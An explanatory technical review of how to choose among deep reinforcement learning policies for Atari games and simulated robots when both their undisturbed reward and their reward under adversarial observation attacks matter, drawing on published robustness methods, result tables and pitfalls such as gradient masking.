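# Choosing among reinforcement learning policies when both nominal reward and reward under attack matter

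## Nominal reward, attacked reward and the three occasions for choosing

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, and has produced agents that play video games from raw screen images and control simulated robots. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make these networks, like other neural networks, perform very badly. Researchers have therefore developed training methods that prepare agents for such attacks. A project that uses these methods soon has many policies to choose from, taken from different points in one training run, from repeated runs and from different methods. The choice depends on both the reward a policy earns undisturbed and the reward it keeps under attack, and a policy that does well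 on one can fail completely on the other.

### Policy, episode, reward and Q-network

Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, has all the parts of the problem in a simple form. The agent moves one paddle against the game's built-in opponent, and gets a reward of 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. An episode is one game, which ends when either side reaches 21 points, so its total reward ranges from −21, if the agent loses every point, to 21, if it wins them all.

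A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, here a paddle movement. The policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) take the last four screen images as input, in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each policy therefore maps 28,224 numbers to one movement.

Many Atari agents make that choice with a Q-network. For an observation s, the network outputs a number, Q(s, a), for each available action a. This number estimates the total future reward if the agent takes a now and plays as well as it can afterwards, with distant rewards counting less than near ones. The policy takes the action with the highest number. Training adjusts the network until each estimate roughly equals the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next observation. These methods are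 usually called DQN, for deep Q-network. In another family, whose best-known member is PPO (proximal policy optimization), the network outputs action probabilities directly.

Nominal reward, R_nom, is the average total reward per episode when nobody interferes. Most of the figures below come from tables in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022), which averages over 20 episodes for each Atari policy. A nominal reward of 21.0 in Pong therefore means that the policy won practically every point in 20 games.

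### Attacks on observations

In this literature, the attacker changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the game. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formulates the problem this way. Any harm therefore comes through the action the agent takes after receiving the altered observation. In a Pong example from Huang and colleagues, the policy picks a good move when given the original image, but misses the ball and loses the point when the image is altered.

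The alteration must be limited, because an attacker who could replace the whole image would have a trivial task. Usually, no input value may change by more than ε, the attack size. Computers commonly store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales these levels to the range from 0 to 1. An attack size of 10/255 therefore lets the attacker make any pixel up to ten levels lighter or darker, about 4% of the full range. The attacker may change every pixel at once and compute a new alteration for each image. Far smaller changes can hurt an unprepared policy. In many of the cases that Huang and colleagues tested, ε = 0.001 cut the reward by half or more. That is a quarter of one brightness level, and rounding the image back to 256 levels removes it. They also tried limiting the total change over all pixels, and in Pong the best attack under that limit drew a false ball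 below the real one. The comparisons of Atari policies below all use the limit per pixel.

Attacked reward, R_adv(ε), is the average total reward per episode under such an attacker. Ideally it would be the lowest reward any attacker within ε could cause. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that nobody can compute this in practice, because finding the worst alteration is computationally hard even for a single image and the number of ways a game can unfold grows exponentially with its length. Published figures give the reward under particular attacks, and the true worst case may be lower.

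The simplest of these attacks is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It calculates once how each pixel affects the network's preference and then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

altered observation = o + ε · sign(∇L)

Here o is the original observation, L measures how far the network's output departs from the action it originally preferred, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this with smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any pixel that has changed by more than ε. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for such tests, takes ten steps by default, while Wu and Vorobeychik took thirty. A learned attacker is a second neural network, trained with reinforcement learning to alter the observations so that the agent's total reward over the episode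 is as low as possible.

FGSM and PGD, in their common form, only push the agent off its preferred action in the present image, and Wu and Vorobeychik point out that the action it takes instead may be nearly as good. A learned attacker, by contrast, can plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the reward under the strongest attacker satisfies a recursive equation of the same type as the one behind ordinary reinforcement learning, so attacking a policy can itself be learned. How much the ranking of policies depends on the attack has to be measured, but random noise is no substitute for any of these attacks. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than noise against a Pong agent.

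### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the quantity that training minimises. In the form that Oikarinen and colleagues gave it, under the name RADIAL, the loss is a mixture:

L = κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_adversarial

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and κ = 1 gives ordinary training. There are two main ways to obtain the adversarial part. One is to run an attack during training and compute the loss on the altered observation. The other, which RADIAL uses for Q-networks, is to calculate bounds on how far any alteration within ε could move the network's outputs, and penalise the network wherever a clearly worse action could overtake the preferred one. Wu and Vorobeychik held κ at 0.8 in some experiments and lowered it from 1 to 0.5 during a run in others. Choosing κ therefore already involves a judgement about how much each kind of performance matters. But κ does not determine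 the result, since runs with identical settings can produce very different policies, as the Pong figures below show.

Early attempts to train agents on altered observations had mixed success. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on altered images and found it more resistant, even to attack sizes other than the one used in retraining. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a method by Behzadan and Munir that periodically adds altered observations to the store of past experience from which a Q-network learns. Zhang and colleagues report that this method raised the attacked reward in Pong from −21 to only −5. They also report that in most environments, naive versions of the idea either made training unstable or added little robustness against strong attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement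 Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the way an attack's effects accumulate over an episode, so that attacks that are too strong leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while weak ones leave it unprepared.

Another option is to train the policy against a learned attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes ATLA, which alternates between training the policy and training the attacker. ATLA can produce policies that withstand strong attacks, but it works poorly with inputs as large as Atari images.

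A curriculum trains the policy more gradually, starting with a small attack size and increasing it in successive phases. Wu and Vorobeychik's method, Bootstrapped Opportunistic Adversarial Curriculum Learning (BCL), repeats each phase and continues from the best result.

### Why one number will not do

Wu and Vorobeychik list 27 Pong policies produced by ordinary training, earlier robust methods and several versions of their own method. Their nominal rewards are nearly equal, with 23 policies at 21.0, three at 20.8 and one at 20.1. Under attack at ε = 10/255, their rewards vary widely. Eleven policies still score above 20, twelve have negative scores, and seven of those twelve lose every point. The seven include the released models of two methods designed for robustness, which were trained for much smaller attacks.

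Nor does the name of the method settle the matter. Three runs of BCL with the RADIAL loss, all with a nominal reward of 21.0, scored −21.0, 21.0 and 21.0 at 10/255. Even the attacked reward at a single size can mislead, as four of the 27 policies show:

| Pong policy | Nominal | ε = 10/255 | ε = 20/255 | ε = 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Curriculum without repeated phases, run 3 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
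| BCL with RADIAL loss, run 3 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −16.6 |
| BCL with attacked observations, no skipping of phases, run 1 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The contrast is unusually stark in Pong because the game is easy and most policies reach the maximum reward. The next table gives the reward of a policy with no adversarial training on six other tasks that recur in the published comparisons. The figures for the games come from Wu and Vorobeychik, and those for Hopper come from Oikarinen and colleagues.

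| Task | What the agent does | Nominal | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari) | Guides a chicken across a busy road, one point per crossing | 33.9 | 0.0 at 10/255 |
| BankHeist (Atari) | Drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks | 1,325.5 | 0.0 at 10/255 |
| RoadRunner (Atari) | Runs along a road, collects seed and evades a coyote | 43,390 | 0 at 10/255 |
| FruitBot (Procgen, games with computer-generated levels) | Steers a robot through gaps in walls and collects fruit | 30.2 | 2.4 at 10/255 |
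| Jumper (Procgen) | Searches a cave-like level for a carrot | 8.7 | 3.4 at 10/255 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | Hops forward on one leg without falling | 2,740.7 | 1,524.2 at 0.075 |

The Procgen figures are for the training levels. On unfamiliar levels, the same Jumper policy earns only 4.2 without an attack. Hopper's attack size is a plain decimal because its inputs are readings of the robot's position and movement rather than pixels.

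In BankHeist, attacked reward alone is no better a guide than nominal reward alone. Two of the adversarially trained policies in Wu and Vorobeychik's table each score 129.0 under attacks of size 5/255 and practically nothing under larger ones. Without an attack, one earns 1,271.0 and the other 778.5. Someone who compared only attacked rewards would see a tie and might pick the second policy, giving up more than a third of the nominal reward for no gain in robustness.

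### Three occasions for choosing

The same pair of measurements serves decisions with different purposes, and a rule that suits one may not suit another.

The earliest decision is which checkpoint, or copy of the network saved during training, to keep from a run. Keeping the last checkpoint by default is sometimes a poor choice. When Wu and Vorobeychik ran a curriculum without repeated phases, the final policy performed extremely poorly, and they reported the best result along the way instead. A run may produce many checkpoints, and thorough attacks are slow. One attack in their evaluation tries up to 1,000 random starting points for every observation. A quick measurement that detects a collapse in performance may therefore be the only practical test at this stage.

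Researchers also have to choose which result to train further. In BCL, they make this choice after every phase, from up to three repeats in Pong and up to five in BankHeist. A candidate's current rewards matter here only as a sign of what it will become after more training. Wu and Vorobeychik maintain that nominal reward is a particularly good sign, because policies with high nominal reward tend to stay more stable in later phases.

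Jumper illustrates how the best policy to train further can differ from the best one to deploy immediately. Wu and Vorobeychik started with two policies, one from ordinary PPO and one from RADIAL. On the training levels at 10/255, the RADIAL policy scored 5.4 and the ordinary policy 3.4, so someone who had to deploy one of them against attacks of that size would have chosen the RADIAL policy. The ordinary policy had the higher nominal reward, 8.7 compared with 6.6. After further training, the three runs that began from the ordinary policy scored between 8.4 and 8.6 at 20/255, and the three that began from the RADIAL policy scored between 7.0 and 8.4. This suggests that higher nominal reward helped, but does not establish it, because there was only one pair of starting policies and the ordinary one was already more robust at 20/255 before the further training.

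Finally, someone must decide which policy to deploy or report. No later phase will repair a defect in a deployed policy, so the choice should depend on the conditions of use. In BankHeist, Wu and Vorobeychik trained one BCL policy further against larger attacks. Its nominal reward barely changed, from 1,225.5 to 1,215.0. Its attacked reward fell from 1,223.5 to 1,010.5 at an attack size of 10/255, but rose from 228.5 to 961.5 at 15/255. The earlier policy is the better one to deploy if attacks will stay within 10/255, and the later one is better if they may reach 15/255.

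A published table serves another purpose, which is to tell readers what results to expect from a method. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore report the median of three runs in their main results and the best run in an appendix. For BCL with the RADIAL loss in Pong, the median run scores −20.9 at 20/255 and the best run scores 21.0. The median shows readers how the method usually performs, but an engineer who already has all three networks would deploy the best one.

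## Finding out whether nominal and attacked reward conflict

A rule for weighing nominal reward against attacked reward is needed only when no single candidate has the highest of both. Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about how often to expect this conflict, largely because they make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. The published results for the Hopper robot include cases with and without a conflict.

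### Why no policy may be best under attack

The theory starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each such move, and a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. Zhang and colleagues added a set B(s) for every state s, made up of the observations that an attacker may show the agent in place of s. They called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For an attack of size ε, B(s) contains everything within ε of s.

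Without an attacker, some policy is always best from every starting state, and it never needs to act at random. Zhang and colleagues proved that both guarantees can fail under attack. Their example has three states in a ring and two actions, staying and moving to the next state. The reward is 1 for moving from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other to the policy.

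| Policy | Value without attack, from states 1, 2, 3 | Value under attack, from states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Toss a coin every time | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The first policy is perfect until the attacker shows the agent state 2 in place of state 1, and state 1 in place of the other two. The agent then takes the wrong action at every step. Under attack, an agent can earn 100 from state 2 only if it stays regardless of the state it sees, but it then earns nothing from state 1, where choosing its action by coin toss would earn 50. So under attack, no policy is best from all three states.

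However, choosing a policy doesn't require finding one that is best from every state. Attacked reward is averaged over the starting states that the task produces, and the policies can be ranked by that average. If every episode begins in state 1, the coin-tosser has the highest attacked reward of the four. If the three starting states are equally likely, always staying ranks first, with an average of 66.7. The theorem therefore does not by itself establish that nominal and attacked reward conflict. They do conflict in the example when the starting states are equally likely, since the first policy has a nominal reward of 100 and an attacked reward of 0, while always staying has 66.7 for both. But this conflict requires an attacker who can pass off any state as any other.

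Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage:

largest loss from any state ≤ α · D, where α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward for one step)

D is the most that an allowed alteration can shift the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. The bound is very loose. In the three-state example, α is 19,802 and no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound rules out anything only if D is below about 0.005. The bound was useful for suggesting a training method that penalises the policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly.

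### The full trade-off curve in a simpler problem

In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), Xu and Mannor already treated the conflict as something to calculate. In their problem, the agent sees the true state, but its model of the environment may be wrong. Nominal performance P is the expected total reward if the best-guess model is right. Robust performance R is the lowest expected total reward over all models the decision maker considers possible.

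Their main result is that, when only the rewards are uncertain, one can compute every non-dominated combination of P and R. The method maximises λP + (1 − λ)R for all values of λ between 0 and 1. Every non-dominated policy is a solution for some λ, and every solution with λ strictly between 0 and 1 is non-dominated. The best attainable value is a piecewise linear function of λ with finitely many segments, so an algorithm can cover all the weights by stepping from one segment to the next. The decision maker can then see the whole trade-off curve before choosing a point on it. In their example, about when to replace an ageing machine, the plan with the lowest nominal cost costs 16.8 nominally and 29.3 in the worst case, while the most cautious plan costs 18.8 and 25.7.

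The calculation fails when transition probabilities are uncertain, because the best compromise may depend on how the agent reached its present state. Xu and Mannor give an example in which the agent chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble worth 8 nominally and 4 at worst. On one route, the agent reaches this choice only if the worst case has already occurred, so the certain 5 beats the gamble's 4. On the other route, it reaches the choice in either case, so with equal weights the gamble is better, totaling 12 (8 + 4) against 10 (5 + 5). A policy based only on the present state cannot make the better choice on both routes.

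Attacks on observations are a different problem, and nobody can trace the trade-off curve between nominal and attacked reward over all the policies a large neural network could represent. A developer has a handful of saved networks, whose rewards give scattered points that may lie well short of the true curve.

### When the best nominal policy is also robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argued that in most practical tasks there is no conflict at the optimum. Let Q* be the exact action values that a Q-network estimates. They assume that, for every state s and every observation s′ within ε of it, the same action is best:

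argmax Q*(s′, a) = argmax Q*(s, a)

An agent that follows Q* then takes the right action whatever the attacker shows it, so the attack does not reduce its reward. No policy can earn more under attack than the best policy earns without one, so the policy with the best nominal reward also has the best reward under attack. The assumption is plausible in Pong, where making some pixels one level lighter does not change the ball's position. It is false in the three-state example, because the attacker can show the agent one state in place of another that requires a different action.

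Li and colleagues considered continuous states and a finite list of actions, and proved that exceptions occur only within ε of a state where actions tie for best or Q* jumps. They estimated the volume of these states at around ε^d in d dimensions, which is tiny. That estimate suits isolated points, but if Q* is continuous, the best action can switch only where two actions tie, and such ties usually form a surface through the state space. The states within ε of a surface have a volume roughly proportional to ε, which is far larger. An agent may also spend much of its time near such a surface. The exceptions could therefore be negligible at ε = 1/255 and matter a good deal at ε = 25/255.

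A sequel, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the assumption with a restriction on the attacker, who may show only observations that have the same best action as the true state. The two optima then agree by construction, but it remains open how closely a real attacker keeps to the restriction. The theory still assumes finitely many actions, although the experiments include Hopper, a robot controlled by continuous forces at its joints. If the best force varies smoothly with the robot's posture, it will be slightly different for almost any altered observation, so the exact condition fails almost everywhere, though the resulting loss may still be small.

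Even if the best nominal policy is robust, ordinary training produces fragile agents. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training keeping the average error in Q small rather than the largest error. A network with a small average error can still have narrow spikes of error, so dense that every state has one within ε. The agent seldom lands on a spike by chance, but an attacker can alter its observation to put it on one every time. Keeping the largest error small removes the spikes, so the only states still vulnerable are those near a point where the best action really changes. Li and colleagues therefore designed CAR-DQN, a training method that concentrates on the largest errors over altered observations.

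On the four Atari games Li and colleagues tested, nominal and attacked reward do not appear to conflict at ε = 1/255. In RoadRunner, training on the average error gave a nominal reward of 43,795 and an attacked reward of 0, while CAR-DQN gave 49,500 and 48,230. CAR-DQN's focus on the largest errors explains only part of this difference. When they kept the altered observations but averaged over the training examples, the agent still earned 40,890 and 36,760.

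Nominal and attacked reward agree less closely at larger attack sizes. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that another CAR-DQN agent for RoadRunner earned 49,398 nominally and at least 47,526 under two attacks at 1/255. The RADIAL agent earned less on both measures, with 46,224 and 45,990. At 5/255, a size neither agent had trained for, the lower of the two attacked rewards was 15,592 for CAR-DQN and 23,248 for RADIAL. Choosing between the agents at 5/255 therefore means weighing CAR-DQN's higher nominal reward against RADIAL's higher reward under attack.

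### Why training reaches different policies anyway

Agreement at the optimum helps only if training reaches it. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) argues that it usually does not. The paper studies policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, which repeatedly adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Ordinary training seeks to increase nominal reward, while adversarial training, in the form the paper calls ARPO, seeks to increase reward under the strongest attacker against the current policy. Under the attacker restriction from the 2025 theory, the two objectives have the same global optimum.

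A walker who only goes uphill stops at the first summit, which may be a low one. Such a place is a stationary point, where the slope is zero and no small step leads higher. The convergence theorem for ARPO promises no more than this. After K steps,

average squared slope ≤ 4σ·√(ΔL/K) + 2M²δ/μ

Here σ measures the noise in the estimated slopes, Δ is how far the initial policy falls short of the best attacked reward, L and M describe how abruptly the slopes can change, μ is the curvature of the attacker's own problem, and δ is the attacker's remaining error. The first term vanishes as K grows, but the second remains unless the attacker is exact. The formula does not show how high the attacked reward is at its peak.

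The attacker changes which policies are local maxima of the reward. Attacked reward can never exceed nominal reward, and the gap is small for a robust policy and large for a fragile one. Switching to attacked reward therefore leaves the scores of robust policies almost unchanged and greatly lowers those of fragile ones. Ordinary training could have improved a robust but mediocre policy by moving through fragile policies to a better one. Under attacked reward, the mediocre policy may be surrounded by policies that score lower, and training stops there. In an example with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the initial policies ended at a poor local maximum of this kind. Li and colleagues also constructed a case in which removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies in two, so any path between the halves that stays within the set has to pass through that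 policy.

Their remedy, BARPO, weakens the attacker used in training. This attacker looks for the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, rather than trying to minimise the total reward. A large change in action often reduces the reward only slightly, so the valleys become shallower. The full version also mixes in the ordinary training objective. The next table gives the nominal reward, followed by the lowest reward under six attacks, for Hopper and three other simulated robots.

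| Robot and attack size | Ordinary PPO | ARPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Choosing between ordinary PPO and ARPO means trading nominal reward against reward under attack on every robot. BARPO beats ARPO on both measures on all four robots, and beats PPO on both for Hopper and Walker2d. On the other two robots, its nominal reward is 4% to 7% lower than PPO's.

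The landscape explanation is less certain than these figures. The proofs show only that small examples with the right shape exist, and the drawings of the landscape are schematic. ARPO's low nominal rewards would also fit other explanations of why training against a very strong attacker goes badly. Better evidence comes from an experiment that weakened the attacker without mixing in the ordinary objective. Both rewards rose on all four robots, although in Hopper the attacked reward rose by only about 4%. If ARPO were simply trading nominal reward for robustness, a weaker attacker should have raised the nominal reward and lowered the attacked reward. In Hopper, mixing the ordinary objective into ARPO while keeping the strongest attacker also worked well, with a nominal reward of 3,699 and an attacked reward of 1,130, so weakening the attacker is not the only way to improve on ARPO.

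### Hopper in 2020 and since

Well before this theory, Zhang and colleagues had found a policy that improved both nominal reward and reward under attack. Their method, SA-PPO, adds to PPO a penalty on the largest change in the average action that altering observations within ε could cause. The convex version calculates an upper limit on that change, while the SGLD version searches for a bad alteration with noisy gradient steps. They compared both versions with ordinary PPO and with PPO trained directly on attacked observations. The table gives their results for Hopper at ε = 0.075, with the lowest reward under five attacks.

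| Hopper agent (2020) | Nominal | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 733 |
| Attacked observations at half of the training steps | 174 | 42 |
| Attacked observations at every training step | 6 | 4 |
| SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| SA-PPO, convex | 3,704 | 1,224 |

The convex agent earns 536 more points than the ordinary one in nominal reward and 491 more under attack. Training on attacked observations at every step nearly destroyed the policy and did not make it more robust. A low nominal reward after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that the two rewards conflict, because the training may have failed.

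Attacks have become stronger since 2020. In that year's Hopper tests, robust Sarsa was the strongest single attack on ordinary PPO. In the 2026 comparison, the ordinary PPO agent earned 756 points under robust Sarsa but only 79 under a learned attacker. A retrained SA-PPO agent held up much better, with a nominal reward of 3,518 and a reward of 1,286 under the worst of six attacks.

Training has also improved. The 2025 sequel by Li and colleagues extended their method to PPO. One of the resulting agents, CAR-PPO with PGD, scored a nominal reward of 3,711 and 1,652 under attack in Hopper. Its nominal reward matches that of the convex SA-PPO agent, and its reward under attack is more than 400 points higher, despite a harder set of attacks. In the published scores, it also beats BARPO on both measures for all four robots, although the main comparison in the 2026 paper does not include it.

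### A test for the candidates at hand

Developers have to test whether a particular set of saved policies presents a trade-off, because no theorem can settle it. They can measure every candidate at the attack size that matters and plot nominal reward against attacked reward. They can then drop any candidate for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If the list is long, they can sort it by nominal reward from highest to lowest, breaking ties by higher attacked reward, and keep each candidate whose attacked reward exceeds that of every candidate above it.

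For the five Hopper agents of 2020, this removes ordinary PPO and the two agents trained on attacked observations, leaving the two SA-PPO agents. The convex agent's nominal reward is 181 points higher than the SGLD agent's, but its reward under attack is 179 points lower. With 50 episodes for each figure, the standard errors of these differences are about 47 and 10 points, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain them. The choice between the two agents therefore depends on how much weight each reward deserves.

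The number of candidates left varies from task to task, even with the same methods. Li and colleagues tested six agents on each of the four robots in 2025:

| Robot | Agents left, with nominal and attacked reward |
|---|---|
| Hopper | CAR-PPO with PGD (3,711 / 1,652), CAR-PPO with SGLD (3,566 / 1,990) |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO (4,875 / 997), CAR-PPO with PGD (4,755 / 4,303) |
| HalfCheetah | CAR-PPO with PGD (5,053 / 4,860) |
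| Ant | Ordinary PPO (5,381 / −3,107), SA-PPO (5,367 / 2,355), CAR-PPO with SGLD (5,056 / 3,088), CAR-PPO with PGD (5,029 / 3,099) |

Nominal and attacked reward don't conflict in HalfCheetah. In Ant, the choice is between SA-PPO, which earns roughly 300 more points of nominal reward, and either version of CAR-PPO, which earns roughly 700 more under attack. Ordinary PPO is a candidate only because it leads SA-PPO by 14 points of nominal reward, which is far too small a gap to trust after 50 episodes, and it loses more than 5,000 points under attack. The two CAR-PPO agents are practically tied, differing by 27 points on one measure and 11 on the other. A further training run could remove the conflict by producing a policy that beats them all on both measures.

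## Measuring attacked reward well enough to rank policies

Dropping a candidate because another beats it on both measures is safe only if the measurements are accurate. Running enough episodes makes the estimate of nominal reward accurate. Attacked reward has a further source of error, because an attack may miss the most harmful alterations. The policy then looks more robust than it is, no matter how many episodes are run. This error inflates some policies' scores far more than others', so it can reverse a ranking.

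### Why the lowest of several attacks should count

Wu and Vorobeychik ran an attack suite of four attacks on their Atari policies:

- Thirty-step PGD follows the gradient repeatedly.
- Random-start FGSM moves every pixel by a random amount within ε, then takes one large step along the gradient.
- The first-change attack repeats random-start FGSM up to 1,000 times on each observation and stops at the first result that changes the agent's action.
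- The worst-action attack makes all 1,000 attempts and uses the one that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value.

The attacked reward is the lowest of the four average rewards. The next table gives the results for three RoadRunner policies at 15/255. The policy in the middle row is a BCL policy trained with the RADIAL loss and then trained further on attacked observations.

| RoadRunner policy | PGD | Random-start FGSM | First-change | Worst-action | Lowest |
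|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCL with RADIAL loss, run 2 | 45,320 | 11,945 | 4,845 | 4,505 | 4,505 |
| BCL with RADIAL loss, then attacked observations | 42,490 | 44,115 | 27,500 | 25,325 | 25,325 |
| BCL with attacked observations, no skipping of phases, run 1 | 4,845 | 40,815 | 42,560 | 42,965 | 4,845 |

Someone who ran only PGD would choose the top policy, although its reward under the worst-action attack is a tenth of its reward under PGD. Running only the worst-action attack would lead them to choose the bottom policy, whose reward falls to 4,845 under PGD. Only the middle policy keeps more than 5,000 points under every attack.

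Averaging over the four attacks would hide most of this difference, because the middle and bottom policies have similar averages, 34,858 and 32,796. The relevant figure is each policy's lowest reward across the attacks, since an attacker can choose the method that works best against the policy in use.

In BankHeist, PGD reveals a weakness that the other attacks miss. One policy, trained at 15/255 without a curriculum, scores 771.0 under random-start FGSM at that size and about 650 under each of the attacks with 1,000 starts, but only 1.0 under PGD. Ranking by random-start FGSM alone would put it above run 2 of BCL with the RADIAL loss, which scores 576.5 under that attack. Ranking by the lowest of the four rewards puts the RADIAL policy ahead, 127.0 to 1.0.

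A likely reason is that the BankHeist policy trained on observations altered by random-start FGSM and learned to resist that attack in particular. Wu and Vorobeychik had the same problem in FruitBot. Random-start FGSM eventually hardly reduced the reward, while PGD still did. They stopped training then because further training on such harmless alterations made the policy less robust. A suite therefore needs at least one attack not used in training. Wu and Vorobeychik's published results for FruitBot and Jumper use only PGD, so those attacked rewards are less reliable than the Atari ones.

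Results at smaller attack sizes can show that an attack at a larger size was too weak, without running any more attacks. An attacker who may change pixels by 20/255 can also make any change within 15/255, so the true worst-case reward can never improve as ε grows. Yet one Freeway policy, from a RADIAL curriculum without repeated phases, has attacked rewards of 11.9 at 10/255, 0.2 at 15/255 and 13.0 at 20/255. The attacks at 20/255 evidently failed to find the worst case. The released RADIAL policy has an attacked reward of 7.9 at 20/255, so it ranks below the other policy if we use the measured 13.0, but above it if we carry forward the 0.2 from 15/255.

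Another useful measurement is the reward for repeating each action regardless of what is on the screen, which would show whether a policy's score under attack reflects any remaining skill. Wu and Vorobeychik left out CoinRun, another Procgen game, because repeating a single action earned about as much as the RADIAL policy at any attack size. In Freeway, several quite different policies score between 21 and 22 under random-start FGSM at 20/255, which may be what an agent earns by always moving the chicken forward.

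### Gradient masking

The RoadRunner policy in the top row earns a nominal reward of 45,320 and exactly the same reward under PGD at 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255, with identical standard errors. PGD apparently never changed the agent's actions in 20 episodes.

The likely cause is gradient masking, which Wu and Vorobeychik call obfuscated gradients. If the network's outputs are flat around the original observation, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even if the attack is allowed to make an alteration that would be harmful.

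Suppose that only one pixel matters, and that the agent's preferred action keeps the same lead until the pixel changes by more than 12 brightness levels in either direction, when another action overtakes it. An attacker who may change the pixel by up to 15 levels can succeed, but not by following the gradient from the original value, because the gradient there is zero. A random start within the allowed range has a 20% chance of landing where the action changes. With 1,000 random starts, the attacker is almost certain to find a change that works.

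Wu and Vorobeychik found gradients of nearly zero almost everywhere in a Pong policy trained by BCL with the RADIAL loss. The policy from run 2 of that method wins every point under PGD at 25/255 but loses every point under the worst-action attack. The flat gradients also kept them from training the policy further on attacked observations.

The training method alone is not enough to predict which attack will work. In BankHeist at 15/255, run 1 of BCL with the RADIAL loss keeps a reward of 931.0 under PGD but only 228.5 under the first-change attack. For run 1 of a RADIAL curriculum without repeated phases, PGD is by far the strongest attack, lowering reward to 45.5, compared with 810.5 under the first-change attack. Both kinds of attack belong in the suite even if every candidate was trained with the same method.

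Attack results are suspect when the reward stays exactly at its nominal value, when a one-step attack does more damage than a thirty-step one, or when the reward rises with ε. Developers can also measure directly how often the gradient is zero. The results for the better RoadRunner policy, in the middle row, are suspect too, because its reward under PGD equals its nominal reward of 42,490 at all three sizes. A thousand random starts cover very little of a space with 28,224 dimensions, so a stronger attack might push the reward well below 25,325. This policy beats the top-row policy on the available evidence, but its worst-case reward is unknown.

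### Attackers that learn

A learned attacker needs no gradients from the policy, so gradient masking cannot stop it in the same way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how to train one. The method freezes the policy and treats it as part of the environment. The attacker observes the true state, chooses how to alter the observation, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Its network outputs a change to every input, and the procedure trims these changes to fit within ε.

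One of their examples uses an agent with no neural network. The agent walks through a grid towards a target while avoiding traps, and its policy is optimal when nobody interferes. The attacker can report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells. Once trained, the attacker repeatedly leads the agent into a trap. The weakness lies in the policy itself, since there is no network whose errors the attacker could exploit.

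Zhang and colleagues compared the learned attacker with robust Sarsa on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa is an attack that estimates the value of the policy's actions and uses the gradient of that estimate. It made the robots stop, which left them with less than a tenth of their normal reward, while the learned attacker made them run backwards and lose points. Two policies that both stop under robust Sarsa might therefore look equally fragile even if one loses far more under a learned attacker.

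A learned attacker is optimal in theory, but its training can fail, and the policy then keeps most of its reward and looks robust even if it isn't. Developers should train several attackers against each candidate, with different random seeds, and use the lowest reward that results. Each candidate needs its own attackers because an attacker trained against one policy may do much less harm to another. This can take as much compute as training the policies, so learned attackers are better suited to a shortlist than to every checkpoint.

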